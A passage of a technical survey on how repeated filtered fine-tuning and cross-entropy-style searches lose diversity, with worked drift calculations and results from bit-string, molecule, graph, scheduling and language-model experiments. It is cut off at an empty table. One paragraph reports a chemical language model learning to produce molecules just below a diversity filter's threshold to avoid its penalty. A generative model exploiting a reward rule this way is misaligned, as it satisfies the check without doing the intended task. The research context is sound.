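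Neural networks follow the formula less closely. Le repeated the experiment with OPT-125m, a small, now outdated language model, restarting from its pretrained weights in every generation. It lost slightly more rare words than predicted in the first generation, but after ten generations it still had 59% of them, whereas drift alone would have left 33%. According to Le, the pretrained weights probably keep supplying words that the training text has lost. If so, filtered fine-tuning recipes that restart from the base model, such as STaR, should resist drift better than recipes such as RAFT that continue from the last round's weights. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) similarly describes the behavior of trained networks as drift plus a bias whose size and direction researchers can measure.

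*How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) used a statistical model to compare ways of reusing older output. When each generation trained on the output of a fixed number of recent models, increasing that number delayed total collapse onto one outcome but did not prevent it. When each generation instead drew on real data and output from all past models, only one of 100 runs collapsed within 500 generations.

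The comparison with drift works best for traits that come in distinct kinds. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) contrasts words, which can vanish, with images, which vary almost continuously and so still allow a model to generate combinations it has never seen. A proof method is more like a word, while the length of an answer is more like a property of an image.

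### What counts as the kept count for a language model

In an EDA, the number of samples kept is a setting. A language model answers many prompts with the same weights, so we have to infer the relevant number from the theory. A reasonable guess is the number of kept answers in which the trait could have appeared.

The number of kept samples that bear on a trait can vary widely, even within one training loop. *Break Step* (2026) describes a loop for models of one to four billion parameters that continues 4,200 prompts in each round and keeps 2,100 of the continuations. For a trait that could appear in any continuation, such as a formal tone, the number is 2,100. For a trait that concerns one prompt, such as the ending of a particular story, it averages half a continuation. Many filtered fine-tuning recipes keep one to four answers per prompt. For a method that suits a whole class of problems,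 the number falls between those for a single prompt and for the whole round.

By this reasoning, drift should first affect the choice between equally good answers to a single prompt. If the model closely fits four kept answers, the expected variety falls to 42% of its starting value after three rounds, whereas variety in a tone shared across 2,100 kept answers stays at 99.9%. If a model's tone narrows sharply after a few rounds with thousands of kept answers, drift is an unlikely cause. A reward model that prefers the tone, or a link between the tone and correct answers, is a better explanation.

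Several factors could change these numbers. Gradient training acts partly like smoothing, which lengthens the half-life. A developer could estimate ρ for a trait by comparing the actual change in its frequency with the change needed to match the kept set. Answers to related prompts influence each other through the shared weights, so the effective kept count for one prompt may exceed the number of its own kept answers. Near-duplicates among the kept answers lower the effective count.

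### Two predictions

If drift matters in filtered fine-tuning, variety among equally good answers should fall faster when the developer keeps fewer answers, even at the same elite fraction. Suppose one model trains on 4 of 16 answers to each prompt and another on 40 of 160. With unlimited samples, the two filters would be equivalent. Under drift, if each model closely fits the answers it trains on and other prompts don't help preserve variety, a choice between two equally good methods would retain 42% of its variety after three rounds in the first model and 93% in the second. A third model that trains on 4 of 160 answers should lose this variety as fast as the first, despite its much stricter filter. The comparison must use answers to the same prompt with the same reward, because removing mistakes also reduces variety and would hide the effect.

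Separate runs from the same starting model should also settle on different neutral traits. In the example with two equally common proof methods and a kept count of 4, two proofs from the same run differ in method 12% of the time after five rounds, while two proofs from different runs still differ 50% of the time, as at the start. Pooling the output of enough runs therefore restores the original variety. A cause that pushes every run in the same direction, such as the reward in Ferbach and colleagues' image experiments, would leave the pooled output narrow too.

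Separate runs can agree even under drift. If the starting model uses one method 80% of the time and a second method otherwise, drift eventually leaves each run with only one of them. About 80% of runs end up with the first method, so two runs agree 68% of the time. Agreement between runs, or similarity between released models, is evidence against drift only when it exceeds what the starting proportions would produce.

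## Optimization experiments: local optima and the remedies for early convergence

Researchers who test optimization algorithms usually know the best solution in advance, so when a search's candidate solutions stop varying, they can tell whether it has found the best one. Their experiments show several kinds of premature convergence, and a remedy for one often doesn't work for another.

### What the theorems guarantee

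*Online Variants of the Cross-Entropy Method* (Szita and Lőrincz, 2008) reports two results that Costa, Jones and Kroese proved about CEM on bit strings with a constant smoothing rate. First, every probability is certain to converge to 0 or 1, so the search ends up producing a single string. Second, if the smoothing rate is small enough, the chance that the search draws the best string at some point is as close to 1 as the user likes. Szita and Lőrincz call these results "rather weak" and describe the search as a "trapped random walk". The final string may not be the best one, even if the search drew the best one earlier, so the user has to keep a record of the best string so far.

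The guarantee also takes a great deal of computation. The proof allows for the worst case, in which every round moves every bit's probability away from the best string. After t rounds at smoothing rate α, a probability that starts at ½ is still at least ½(1 − α)ᵗ. For n bits, each sample therefore has a chance of at least 2⁻ⁿ(1 − α)ⁿᵗ of being the best string. With N samples per round, these chances add up to about N / (2ⁿ·n·α) over the whole run, and the probability of never drawing the best string is at most e to the power of minus that sum.

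For 20 bits and 100 samples per round, a 95% guarantee requires a smoothing rate of about 0.0000016. The sum has to reach 3, which takes over three million samples, even though only about a million strings exist. Random guessing would need about as many. A real search is usually much faster because the scores guide it, but the theorem holds for every possible score, including ones that give no guidance.

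For continuous problems, too, whether ordinary CEM reaches the optimum depends on the score function and the elite fraction, as Joseph and Bhatnagar (2018) note in *A Cross Entropy based Optimization Algorithm with Global Convergence Guarantees*. Their own guarantee applies to a modified algorithm and a particular class of functions.

### Problems that mislead a search

When a search stalls on a slope, the filter has been moving the samples in the right direction, but they lose their spread before they reach the top. On a deceptive problem, the better-scoring samples lead away from the best solution. A needle-in-a-haystack problem falls between these two cases, because the search drifts at random until it samples the needle.

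In the Jump problem, a string's score rises with each 1 it contains, except in a valley of low scores around the best string. *From Understanding Genetic Drift to a Smart-Restart Mechanism for Estimation-of-Distribution Algorithms* (Zheng and Doerr, 2022) tested a version with 50-bit strings, in which the score rises steadily up to 40 ones. A string with 41 ones scores worse than any string with 40 or fewer, and the score keeps falling up to 49 ones. The string with 50 ones has the highest score.

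A classical evolutionary algorithm that alters one string at a time gets stuck at 40 ones, and then needs about 2.2 × 10¹⁷ attempts on average to flip the right ten bits at once. Zheng and Doerr used the compact genetic algorithm, an EDA that draws two strings per round and, at each position where they differ, moves the probability a fixed step towards the better string's value. With small enough steps, its median time to find the best string was under 4 million evaluations. With larger steps, almost every run failed to find it within 625 million.

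The difference comes from how the model spreads its uncertainty. If all 50 probabilities are at 0.8, a typical string has 40 ones, but one string in 70,000 has all 50. If instead 40 probabilities have risen to 49/50 and the other ten have fallen to 1/50, the limits that Zheng and Doerr imposed, a typical string still has about 40 ones, but the chance of drawing all 50 is one in 2.2 × 10¹⁷, the same as for the classical algorithm. The average number of ones is nearly the same in both models, so it can't be used to tell which one can still find the best string.

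The DeceptiveLeadingBlocks problem scores bits in pairs from left to right. Each 11 adds two points until the first pair that is not 11. That pair adds one point if it is 00 and none if it is 01 or 10, and later pairs don't count. A search that changes one bit at a time therefore has to pass through a lower score to get from 00 to 11.

Whether a filter falls for this depends on the elite fraction. Take the first unsolved pair, and let p be the probability of a 1 at each of its two positions. The filter keeps the 11s first and fills the remaining places with 00s. If 11s make up less than the elite fraction τ, the new probability is

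p′ = p² / τ

This is larger than p only if p is above the elite fraction τ, assuming unlimited samples and a model that treats the two bits as independent.

| Elite fraction | Start at p = 0.45 | Start at p = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Falls towards 00 | Falls towards 00 |
| 25% | Reaches 11 | Falls towards 00 |
| 10% | Reaches 11 | Reaches 11 |

Later pairs, like the late bits in LeadingOnes, can drift below the tipping point before they start to affect selection, and selection then drives them the rest of the way down. This can happen even when the search starts at p = 0.5, which looks safe for a strict filter.

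Proofs are consistent with these findings. Zheng and Doerr cite Lehre and Nguyen's result that, for the basic bit-string EDA with ordinary elite fractions, the expected running time is at least exponential in the number of samples per round if that number grows more slowly than the number of bits. A modest increase in samples therefore may not help. With enough samples per round, roughly n·log n for n bits, the algorithm solves the problem quickly. Lehre and Nguyen also proved a moderate running time for a much stricter filter, which keeps μ samples out of roughly μ².

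A software bug that needs changes to two files could be a deceptive problem for filtered fine-tuning. Changing both files passes every test, changing neither passes some, and changing only one breaks the program. A language model can learn that the two changes belong together, so with an exact fit and unlimited samples, the share of full fixes would never fall. With limited samples, it can. If one answer in 1,000 contains the full fix and the developer draws 100, there is about a 90% chance that none of them does, and training then reinforces leaving both files unchanged.

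### Two equally good optima

A search can also lose a solution that is as good as the one it keeps. In the experiment with restricted Boltzmann machines described earlier, Ollivier and colleagues used strings of 40 bits with two best solutions that were exact opposites. A string's score depended on how closely it matched the nearer of the two, and the filter kept the top 20% of samples. The ordinary gradient lost one solution in every run, while the natural gradient mostly kept both.

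The difference comes from how each gradient measures the size of a step. The natural gradient measures it by the change in the distribution, so it avoids moving probability between equally good solutions, which would change the distribution without improving the score. The ordinary gradient measures it by the change in the weights, so a step that improves the score may also shift probability between those solutions if the shift requires only a small change in the weights. Ollivier and colleagues conclude that their method loses as little diversity as possible, provided the model starts out diverse.

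This experiment shows that a model able to represent two solutions can still lose one, so a language model's flexibility may not be enough to preserve both. It is weaker evidence that fine-tuning will lose one, because the natural-gradient method takes one small step per batch of samples, whereas fine-tuning takes many steps on the same kept answers. As fine-tuning gets closer to fitting those answers exactly, the choice of gradient matters less, because both gradients lead to the proportions in the kept set. The experiment also used a small network and tested the ordinary gradient only in its plain form, while language-model developers mostly use optimizers that rescale the step for each weight.

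Switching to the natural gradient isn't practical for a large model. The exact calculation needs a matrix with one row and one column per weight, which for seven billion weights means about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries.

### Widening the search

Adaptive variance scaling is a remedy for searches that stall on a slope. After each fit, the algorithm multiplies the variance by a factor that starts at 1. The factor grows by about 11% if the latest round improved on the best score and otherwise shrinks by 10%. Bosman and Grahl tested the method on six functions of 5 and 25 variables, with 100 runs for each setting and an elite fraction of 30%. The table gives the share of runs that reached the target for the functions listed.

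| Function | Source of difficulty | Without scaling | With scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parabolic ridge | Target far along a slope | 0% | 100% |
| Rosenbrock | Narrow, curved valley | 0% | 100% |
| Griewank, 5 variables | Bowl covered in small ripples | 0% | 100% |
| Michalewicz, 5 variables | Local optima and long flat channels | 20% | 21% |
| Michalewicz, 25 variables | The same | 0% | 1% |

On the ridge and in the valley, the unscaled search failed even with 12,800 samples per round, while the scaled search needed 25 to 100. Scaling barely helped on Michalewicz's function. Griewank's function has more local optima, so their number can't explain this. A likelier reason is that the ripples in Griewank's function lie on one large bowl, so a wide enough sample still indicates where the bottom is.

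Variance scaling takes time to work. Bosman, Grahl and Thierens (2007), in *Adapted maximum-likelihood Gaussian models for numerical optimization with continuous EDAs*, followed one run on a simple slope. With an elite fraction of 30%, each fit kept about 27% of the variance, so the spread could grow only once the scaling factor exceeded 3.7. The factor took about 20 rounds to reach that level, and then the search accelerated down the slope.

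The method can also widen a search that needs to narrow, because improvements are common near an optimum and make the factor grow. *SDR*, by Bosman, Grahl and Rothlauf, therefore lets the factor grow only when the improved samples lie, on average, more than one standard deviation from the centre. When the model has the wrong shape, however, few samples improve and the method shrinks the variance, as *Cross Entropy and Adaptive Variance Scaling in Continuous EDA* (Cai, Sun and colleagues, 2007) shows. On one of the paper's test functions, this caused the premature convergence that the method was meant to prevent.

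Sometimes the search has plenty of spread, but in a useless direction. Bosman and colleagues give the example of samples filling a square on a slope that descends towards one corner. The kept samples form a triangle in that corner, with its long side running across the slope. The fitted distribution stretches the same way, so multiplying its variance mostly adds samples that are no better. Their remedy moves about a fifth of the new samples further in the direction the mean last moved, which gradually turns the distribution downhill. For language models, this suggests that a measure of total variety can mislead, because the answers may vary mainly in ways that don't affect their quality.

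Another way to widen the search is to add extra variance after each fit. Szita and Lőrincz did this in 2006 to tune a program that plays Tetris. CEM searched for the 22 weights that the program used to rate board positions, drawing 100 candidates per round and keeping the best ten. Without the extra variance, the program cleared about 21,000 rows per game. Adding a constant variance of 4 raised this to about 73,000, and adding an amount that started at 5 and fell to zero over 50 rounds raised it to about 349,000.

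The formulas for a slope explain both improvements. When the top tenth is kept, each fit leaves 17% of the variance. If the algorithm then adds 4 to the variance, the standard deviation settles at about 2.2 instead of falling to zero, and the mean can keep moving by 3.8 units per round. Fading noise did better because constant noise prevents the search from settling once it reaches a good region. The user has to choose how fast the noise fades, and a poor choice brings back either early convergence or the failure to settle.

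Raising the sampling temperature is the nearest equivalent for a language model, whose answers have no single variance to multiply. A higher temperature makes unusual answers more likely, whether they are good or bad.

### Slower steps, limits and larger samples

Slower smoothing counters drift. The compact genetic algorithm allows a direct test of this, since the step size is its only setting. On the LeadingOnes problem with 50 bits, Zheng and Doerr found one clear best step size. Each doubling of the step beyond it typically multiplied the running time by at least ten, while smaller steps lengthened the running time only roughly in proportion. Erring toward small steps is therefore much safer.

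Steps that are too small still slow the search. An earlier theoretical analysis had led to a step of about 1/148,000 for counting ones in a 100-bit string with noisy scores. When Zheng and Doerr used that step, the median run took 5.7 million evaluations, while steps between 1/64 and 1/256 needed fewer than 20,000.

With 30 bits and medium-sized steps, runs with exact scores on the deceptive blocks were far slower than runs with noisy scores, and a fair number of the exact-score runs failed. Zheng and Doerr say they have no explanation for this.

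Limits on the probabilities allow a search to recover lost values. The usual rule for n bits keeps every probability between 1/n and 1 − 1/n. If a 400-bit search has one bit at the wrong limit and all the others at the right one, about one sample in 1,100 is the best string, so a few thousand samples will probably find it. With ten wrong bits, the best string is too rare to find by sampling, as in the Jump example. Limits also prevent complete convergence, since only 37% of samples are the best string even when every bit is at the right limit. Mixing reference data into the training set, as Ferbach and colleagues did, gives a generative model's probabilities a similar lower limit.

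Drawing and keeping more samples reduces drift and makes rare solutions more likely to appear, but it is a poor remedy on a slope. Bosman and colleagues first started their unscaled search with samples spread evenly around the optimum, between −7.5 and 7.5 on each variable. They then shifted the range to between −10 and 5, which still contained the optimum, but off-centre. After this shift, models that learned all the correlations between variables needed a number of samples that grew exponentially with the number of variables. A larger batch helped only by including enough good samples around the optimum from the start, which becomes very unlikely with many variables.

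### Smart restarts

Users rarely know in advance how many samples a problem needs. They also can't detect drift during a run, because a probability close to 0 or 1 looks the same whether selection or chance moved it there. Zheng and Doerr therefore stop each run at about the point where drift becomes a serious risk. The time to reach that point grows with the square of the number of samples per round. Their method starts with very few samples per round, stops after a budget proportional to the square of that number, then doubles the number and restarts from scratch. Each budget is four times the previous one, so all the earlier runs together use only about a third of the last budget.

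They compared this with the settings from a CEM textbook on two problems. The goal in max-cut is to divide 400 linked points into two groups so that the links between the groups have the greatest total weight. Bipartition is the same problem with 600 points and fixed group sizes. The textbook uses 1,000 samples and keeps the top 10% for max-cut, and 6,000 samples and the top 1% for bipartition. The table gives the median number of evaluations over 20 runs, with two budgets for the restarts.

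| Problem | Limits on probabilities | Textbook settings | Restarts, large budget | Restarts, small budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-cut | Yes | 19,000 | 8,908 | 8,430 |
| Max-cut | No | 20,000 | 849,292 | 19,182 |
| Bipartition | Yes | 84,000 | 58,376 | 26,942 |
| Bipartition | No | 84,000 | 702,344 | 26,430 |

On max-cut without limits on the probabilities, five of the 20 runs with textbook settings never found the best division, because some probabilities had reached the wrong extreme (0 or 1). These runs kept 100 samples per round and typically lasted about 20 rounds, much less than the 69-round half-life of a neutral trait. But the model has 400 probabilities, and a single one at the wrong extreme is enough to keep a run from finding the best division.

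Restarts with a large budget did badly without limits, because a search that has frozen on the wrong string can't recover and wastes the rest of its budget. With a small budget, such runs end early.

These experiments ended when a run found the known best solution. A developer who fine-tunes a language model usually doesn't know the highest possible score, so can't be sure when to stop restarting. Restarting also means going back to the original model, because a run that started from a collapsed model would begin with less variety.

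### Mixture models

If good solutions lie in two separate regions, a single normal distribution fits them badly. Suppose half the kept samples lie near −10 and half near 10. The refitted distribution is centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 10, so 38% of the next samples fall between −5 and 5, where there may be nothing useful. A mixture model avoids this by combining several normal distributions, each with its own centre and weight.

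Moss (2020), in *Cross-Entropy Method Variants for Optimization*, places one mixture component on every elite sample and runs a small CEM search from each. To reduce the number of compute-heavy evaluations, these searches use a surrogate, a statistical model that predicts scores from the samples evaluated so far. Moss reports that, on a test function with many local optima, the surrogate-based method got stuck less often than plain CEM with the same number of evaluations. Moss attributes the improvement to the surrogate, so the result does not isolate the effect of the mixture.

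A mixture has more parameters to fit, so it needs more samples. It also doesn't preserve two equally good regions indefinitely, because drift eventually gives one component all the weight. But it allows more time to compare the regions before the search converges on one.

### Does any rule for the elite fraction survive?

Although there are many benchmarks, they provide limited evidence about the elite fraction because most researchers fix it in advance. Bosman and Grahl set it to 30%, following a rule of thumb published in 1999. Zheng and Doerr varied the number of samples but kept the textbook elite fractions for max-cut and bipartition, which differ by a factor of ten.

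Keeping more than half the samples is a bad idea both in theory and on the deceptive blocks. On a slope, the search then stalls at any step size, and on the blocks, it starts on the wrong side of the tipping point. Below one half, the best fraction to keep depends on the problem. A stricter filter moves the search further along a slope and helps it resist the deceptive blocks, but unless the developer draws more samples, it also keeps fewer of them, which speeds up drift.

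It therefore makes sense to choose the kept count first, based on the number of rounds and the number of traits worth preserving. The elite fraction then depends on how many samples the developer can draw. This is not a universal rule, since Zheng and Doerr cite proofs that an EDA with limits on its probabilities can efficiently maximize the number of ones with very few samples, despite strong drift. But they know of no case in which strong drift makes an EDA fundamentally faster, so the larger kept count remains the safer choice.

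## Experiments with neural generators of molecules, graphs and schedules

Most of the optimization benchmarks used simple models, such as a list of bit probabilities or a normal distribution. Chemists, mathematicians and scheduling researchers run the same loop with neural networks that build each candidate piece by piece, as a language model does. A fixed program scores the candidates, so human raters' preferences cannot explain any loss of variety. Some of these searches last for thousands of rounds.

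### Molecules

Chemical language models write molecules in SMILES, a notation that represents atoms and bonds as a line of text. Paracetamol, for example, is CC(=O)Nc1ccc(O)cc1. In *GuacaMol*, Brown, Fiscato and colleagues (2018) set design tasks for such models and tested several baseline methods. One baseline, hill-climbing, is filtered fine-tuning with graded rewards. A network trained on about 1.3 million known molecules samples 8,192 new ones, trains on the best 1,024 and repeats this for 20 rounds.

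With 1,024 samples kept per round, drift alone would leave 98% of the variety in a common neutral trait after 20 rounds. Selection is the greater threat, because at this elite fraction of 12.5%, a normal distribution on a slope would lose 99% of its spread in six rounds.

*Augmented Hill-Climb increases reinforcement learning efficiency for language-based de novo molecule generation* (Thomas, O'Boyle and colleagues, 2022) compared hill-climbing at its published settings with a version that used much smaller batches. The reward was a docking score, a program's estimate of how well a molecule binds to a protein. All versions had a diversity filter, which lowers the reward of molecules that resemble earlier ones. The table gives the processor hours needed for the average score to reach a given percentage of its starting value.

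| Method | 140% | 160% | 180% | 200% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill-climbing, large batches | 114 | 177 | 218 | Not reached |
| Hill-climbing, small batches | 31 | 52 | Not reached | Not reached |
| Augmented Hill-Climb | 16 | 72 | 151 | 216 |

The small-batch version reached 160% in less than a third of the time, but it soon produced mostly repeated or invalid molecules and never reached 180%. The large-batch version reached 180% from the same starting network with about the same number of molecules, so the small-batch version's collapse was premature.

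The comparison does not identify the cause. Small batches leave fewer molecules to keep, which speeds up drift, but they also mean more rounds of selection for the same number of molecules. Drift in neutral traits cannot explain the invalid molecules, because validity affects the reward. Repeated training on a few strings may have damaged the network's ability to generate valid SMILES, a failure that the theory of CEM does not cover.

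Augmented Hill-Climb, the method that Thomas and colleagues proposed, adds a pull towards the starting model. For each molecule y with reward R(y), training moves the network's log-probability towards

ln p₀(y) + σ · R(y)

Apart from a normalizing constant, this target is the KL-penalized optimum with β = 1/σ. An older method, REINVENT, uses the same target but trains on every sampled molecule. A poor molecule has a reward near zero, so training on it mostly pulls the network back to where it started. Augmented Hill-Climb trains only on the top-scoring molecules. Over 100 rounds of 64 molecules, it raised the average docking score to as much as 205% of its starting value, compared with 128% for REINVENT, but it also produced more repeated molecules.

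A diversity filter reduced the repeats in most of these short runs but failed in runs of 500 rounds. The filter applied only to molecules that scored above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the longer runs, the average score settled near 0.8 and the molecules became alike. Thomas and colleagues concluded that the network had learned to produce molecules just below the threshold, where repetition carried no penalty. Scores for different proteins converged on the same threshold, which makes it fairly clear that the filter had created a local optimum. A second filter, with a threshold of 0.5 and a gradual penalty, kept the molecules varied and allowed similar gains in score.

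Repeats are not always a sign of failure. One task for tuning the filters was to generate molecules with the formula C₁₁H₂₄. Only 159 exist, so even a perfect search must eventually repeat some.

Augmented Hill-Climb has also produced molecules that bound to their intended protein in laboratory tests. In *Identification of nanomolar adenosine A2A receptor ligands using reinforcement learning*, 88% of the designs tested did so.

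### The share kept and the number of runs

*REINFORCE-ING Chemical Language Models for Drug Discovery* (Thomas, Bou and colleagues, 2025) varied the share of molecules kept for training, using 23 tasks with a budget of 10,000 molecules each. Compared with training on every molecule, keeping only the best raised the average score of the top ten by up to about 10% and reduced the number of distinct molecules by only about 4%. Higher learning rates reduced that number by up to 26% and improved efficiency by at most 5%. Drift and overfitting could each have contributed to both losses. Keeping a smaller share also meant keeping fewer molecules, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of share and number.

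When the researchers tuned all the settings for fast improvement, the share of distinct molecules fell from 97% to 45%, but the average score of the top ten rose from 0.69 to 0.77. A search can therefore lose much of its variety and still find better solutions, at least within this budget.

A KL penalty raised diversity by up to 12% in the 2025 study but did not prevent collapse in the 2022 experiments. The two studies used opposite directions of the divergence, and only the 2025 direction strongly penalizes losing outputs that the starting model would produce. This may explain the different results, but the training methods also differed.

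*Test-Time Training Scaling Laws for Chemical Exploration in Drug Design* (Thomas, Bou and De Fabritiis, 2025) introduces a benchmark with known best solutions. Each of its four tasks has two to four target molecules, and the reward is the similarity to the nearest target. All the targets earn the same top reward, but a full score requires finding every one. No method did this with 10,000 molecules, and the best ones mostly got closer to a single target. In one task, two methods that started from the same network approached different targets.

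The benchmark score rose with the logarithm of the number of independent runs, so each doubling added about the same amount. Training one network for longer gave diminishing returns, even with a bonus for exploration. This fits the prediction that separate runs lose different kinds of output and that pooling them restores variety. But it does not show that drift is responsible. Selection could also make runs differ, because if a run's early samples happen to resemble one target, selection will favor that target from then on. Drift in the strict sense would require the targets to stay equally rewarding throughout the search, not only at the end.

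### Graphs

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with edges joining some pairs of them. Wagner (2021), in *Constructions in combinatorics via neural networks*, used CEM with a small neural network to look for graphs that disprove published conjectures. The network builds a graph by including or leaving out each possible edge in turn, which takes 171 steps for 19 vertices. It starts with random weights and trains on the top-scoring graphs from each round. The share kept is adjustable, and Wagner's plots track the best 10%. In some searches, the few best graphs also stayed in the pool until better ones replaced them.

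One conjecture set a minimum for the sum of two properties of a connected graph: its largest eigenvalue (a number calculated from its table of connections) and the size of its largest set of edges in which no two share a vertex. For 19 vertices, the conjectured minimum was 5.24. After about 5,000 rounds, the search found a 19-vertex graph with a sum of 5.16, which disproved the conjecture.

A search for a 30-vertex counterexample to another conjecture seemed to get stuck. After a few days, every graph in the top 10% had essentially the same structure, a long path with a star near its middle. A counterexample needed a score below zero, but the best graph still scored about 0.4. Wagner stopped the run, varied the structure by hand at larger sizes and found a counterexample with 203 vertices.

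This was probably not premature convergence, although it looks like it. Wagner thinks 203 vertices may be close to the smallest size for a counterexample. If so, no 30-vertex graph could have disproved the conjecture, however varied the samples were. The best graph was also still changing when the run ended.

Another problem was to find two graphs with the same set of eigenvalues, only one of which had a certain regularity. None of Wagner's scoring rules worked well, and the successful runs seemed to be coincidences. This resembles the needle-in-a-haystack problem, so drift may have dominated these runs.

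Wagner's main safeguard against settling on poor graphs was to choose the learning rate by experiment. Ghebleh, Al-Yakoob and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for graph theory, I. Reimplementation of Wagner's approach*, added a way to free a stuck search during a run. They had found that most graphs in a batch eventually become the same locally optimal graph, apart from their vertex labels. When the best score stops improving for a set number of rounds, their program makes a growing share of the edge decisions at random. It returns to the original share as soon as the score improves.

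The random decisions act like limits on the probabilities, because they keep every edge possible. If the program makes 1% of the decisions by coin toss, a network that would otherwise always produce the same 20-vertex graph will still produce it 39% of the time. The other samples will differ from it only slightly. A better graph that differs in dozens of edges would remain almost impossible to reach.

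In one search that used the random decisions, the best score rose from 2.21 in round 500 to 2.35 in round 925. The random decisions may have helped the search escape a local optimum, but there was no comparison run without them, so the extra rounds could explain the gain equally well.

Ghebleh and colleagues tested 68 conjectures and disproved 25 with the neural search. An exhaustive search of certain 12-vertex graphs disproved five more. Those five are weak evidence of premature convergence, because the neural search mostly used 20-vertex graphs and so could not have found the smaller counterexamples. Other follow-ups changed how the network builds a graph. In one that *A Systematization of the Wagner Framework* (2024) describes, the network flips edges, which may make early decisions easier to reverse.

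### Schedules

*LM-GRASP* (Mezmaz and Danoy, 2026) uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to search for the order in which 50 jobs should go through 20 machines so that the last job finishes as early as possible. The network writes out an order one job at a time. It starts with random weights and trains on an archive of the best 5,000 orders found so far, which initially holds random orders. In each round, the network generates 10,000 new orders, a local search improves them, and the program discards exact duplicates before updating the archive.

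On ten standard problems, the method averaged a finishing time of 3,772, compared with 3,800 for a conventional method on the same hardware. But the number of new orders that improved the archive fell from about 8,986 in the first round to 299 in the 25th, and duplicates became more common.

Mezmaz and Danoy see this as the natural result of using up the promising regions. But the best known schedules average 3,708, and none of the 100 runs matched the best known schedule for its problem. The search was losing variety before it found the best solutions, although its results were still improving when the five-hour limit ended each run.

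With 5,000 independent orders in the archive, drift would remove only about 0.5% of the variety in a neutral trait over 25 rounds. But the program removes only exact duplicates, so the archive could consist of slight variations on a few schedules, and drift would then be much faster. Measuring how much the archived orders differ would help settle this. A larger archive would test for drift, and new runs from different random orders would show whether each run gets stuck in a different place.

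From the fifth round on, the network's new orders were better on average than the ones it had trained on. If it had only reproduced its training orders, it would have matched their average, so it may be combining good features from different orders. The sampling rule may also help, because it limits each choice to the ten most probable next jobs, which could exclude many poor orders.

### Protein sequences

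In protein design, the score often comes from a statistical model trained on measured proteins, and this model can be badly wrong about unfamiliar sequences. Conditioning by adaptive sampling, which David Brookes and two coworkers published in 2019, therefore keeps the search close to the starting distribution. The generator can be a variational autoencoder, a neural network that turns random numbers into sequences. Brookes and colleagues list it among several models for EDAs.

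The method gives each sampled sequence x the training weight

(p₀(x) / pₜ(x)) · P(success | x)

where p₀ is the starting distribution, pₜ is the current one and the last factor is the estimated probability that x meets the current goal. The ratio cancels the effect of earlier rounds. With unlimited samples and an exact fit, each round therefore produces the starting distribution filtered once by the current goal. Ordinary filtering would apply the new filter on top of all the earlier ones.

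This should also limit drift. If chance has halved the frequency of a neutral trait, the ratio doubles the weight of samples that have it, so its expected share returns to the starting value. The correction cannot restore a trait that has disappeared, and it makes the fit noisier when the weights are very uneven. If 10 samples have a weight of 10 and 90 have a weight of 0.1, the fit is about as noisy as one based on 12 equally weighted samples.

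### What carries over to language models

These searches use all their samples on one task. Hill-climbing keeps 1,024 molecules for a single objective, far more than most language-model recipes keep per prompt, so these experiments may understate how much language models drift between equally good answers. They probably overstate the effects of long selection, because they run for many more rounds than those recipes do.

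Wagner's network and the scheduling network began with random weights, so they had no earlier knowledge to lose. The chemical models are closer to language models because they first learn from existing examples, but those examples cover only molecules. A model with much broader training may be less likely to collapse the way the chemical models did into invalid SMILES, but these experiments cannot test that.

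The failure of the first diversity filter is more directly relevant to language models. Penalizing repetition only among high-scoring answers gives a model the same incentive to repeat answers that score just below the threshold.

The type of network may also matter. In the 2022 molecule experiments, a standard transformer produced repeated or invalid molecules more readily than the older recurrent network, and a modified transformer was more stable. Both transformers had only four layers, so the result may not hold for large language models.

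## Language-model experiments: what happens to diversity over rounds of filtering

Researchers disagree about how repeated filtered fine-tuning affects the variety of a language model's answers. In some experiments, a model allowed many tries per problem solves at least as many problems after training as before. In others, it solves fewer, or its correct answers become more alike. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what researchers use to judge the answers and what they count as variety.

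Singh and colleagues (2023) trained PaLM 2 on competition problems from the MATH dataset and programming exercises from APPS, and pass@k rose at every k they tried. Costello, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Think, Prune, Train, Improve*, trained small Gemma 2 models on grade-school math word problems from GSM8K and on programming contest problems. Pass@20 and pass@50 stayed roughly stable after the first round or two, while pass@1 kept rising.

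Three other studies found losses of diversity. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, had Qwen-1.5 models judge their own answers to math problems, and pass@k fell at large k. Wu, Li and Liu (2025), in *Progress or Regress?*, found that correct answers to the same problem became more alike. Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*, found that hard problems were scarce in the training data and that the gains soon stopped.

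All of these models are now outdated. The table counts only rounds of training on the model's own answers, so it excludes the initial pass over human-written solutions in the last two studies.

| Study | What passes the filter | Kept per problem | Rounds | Finding on variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Correct answers | Up to 10 of 32 or 64 | Up to 3 | Pass@k rises at every k |
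| Costello and colleagues | Correct answers | 1 of 10 | 3 or 4 | Pass@20 and pass@50 rise, then level off |
| Song and colleagues | Answers the model approves | All approved | 3 or 4 | Pass@k falls at large k |
| Wu and colleagues | Correct answers | All correct, of 50 | 4 | Correct answers become more alike |
| Ding and colleagues | Correct answers | All correct, of 8 | 3 | Few hard problems in the training data |

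### A fallible judge removes rare solutions

The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in which Song and colleagues changed only the judge. At first, a Qwen-1.5 model with 7 billion parameters answered GSM8K questions, labeled each of its answers correct or incorrect, and trained on the ones it had approved. Over three rounds, pass@k rose for small k but fell for large k, up to the maximum tested, 128. The fall disappeared when they filtered with the reference answers instead, but it returned when a 72-billion-parameter model from the same family was the judge.

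A judge can cause this loss even with unlimited samples and an exact fit. Suppose a model answers a problem correctly in 5% of draws, gives one popular wrong answer in 60% and gives other wrong answers in the remaining 35%. The judge approves the popular wrong answer 90% of the time, the unfamiliar correct answer 50% of the time and the other wrong answers 30% of the time. After three rounds, the popular wrong answer makes up 97% of the model's answers and the correct one 1.4%, and pass@32 has dropped from 81% to 36%. With a perfect checker, all of the model's answers would have been correct after one round.

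This narrowing is therefore selection towards the wrong target, so keeping more samples, the remedy for drift, would not help. The wrong target also explains why there was no such fall in the two favorable studies, since both filtered by reference answers or program tests.

The results for the smaller Gemma model, with 2 billion parameters, show what happens with a reliable filter. All figures are percentages.

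| Round | GSM8K pass@1 | GSM8K pass@20 | Contests pass@1 | Contests pass@50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
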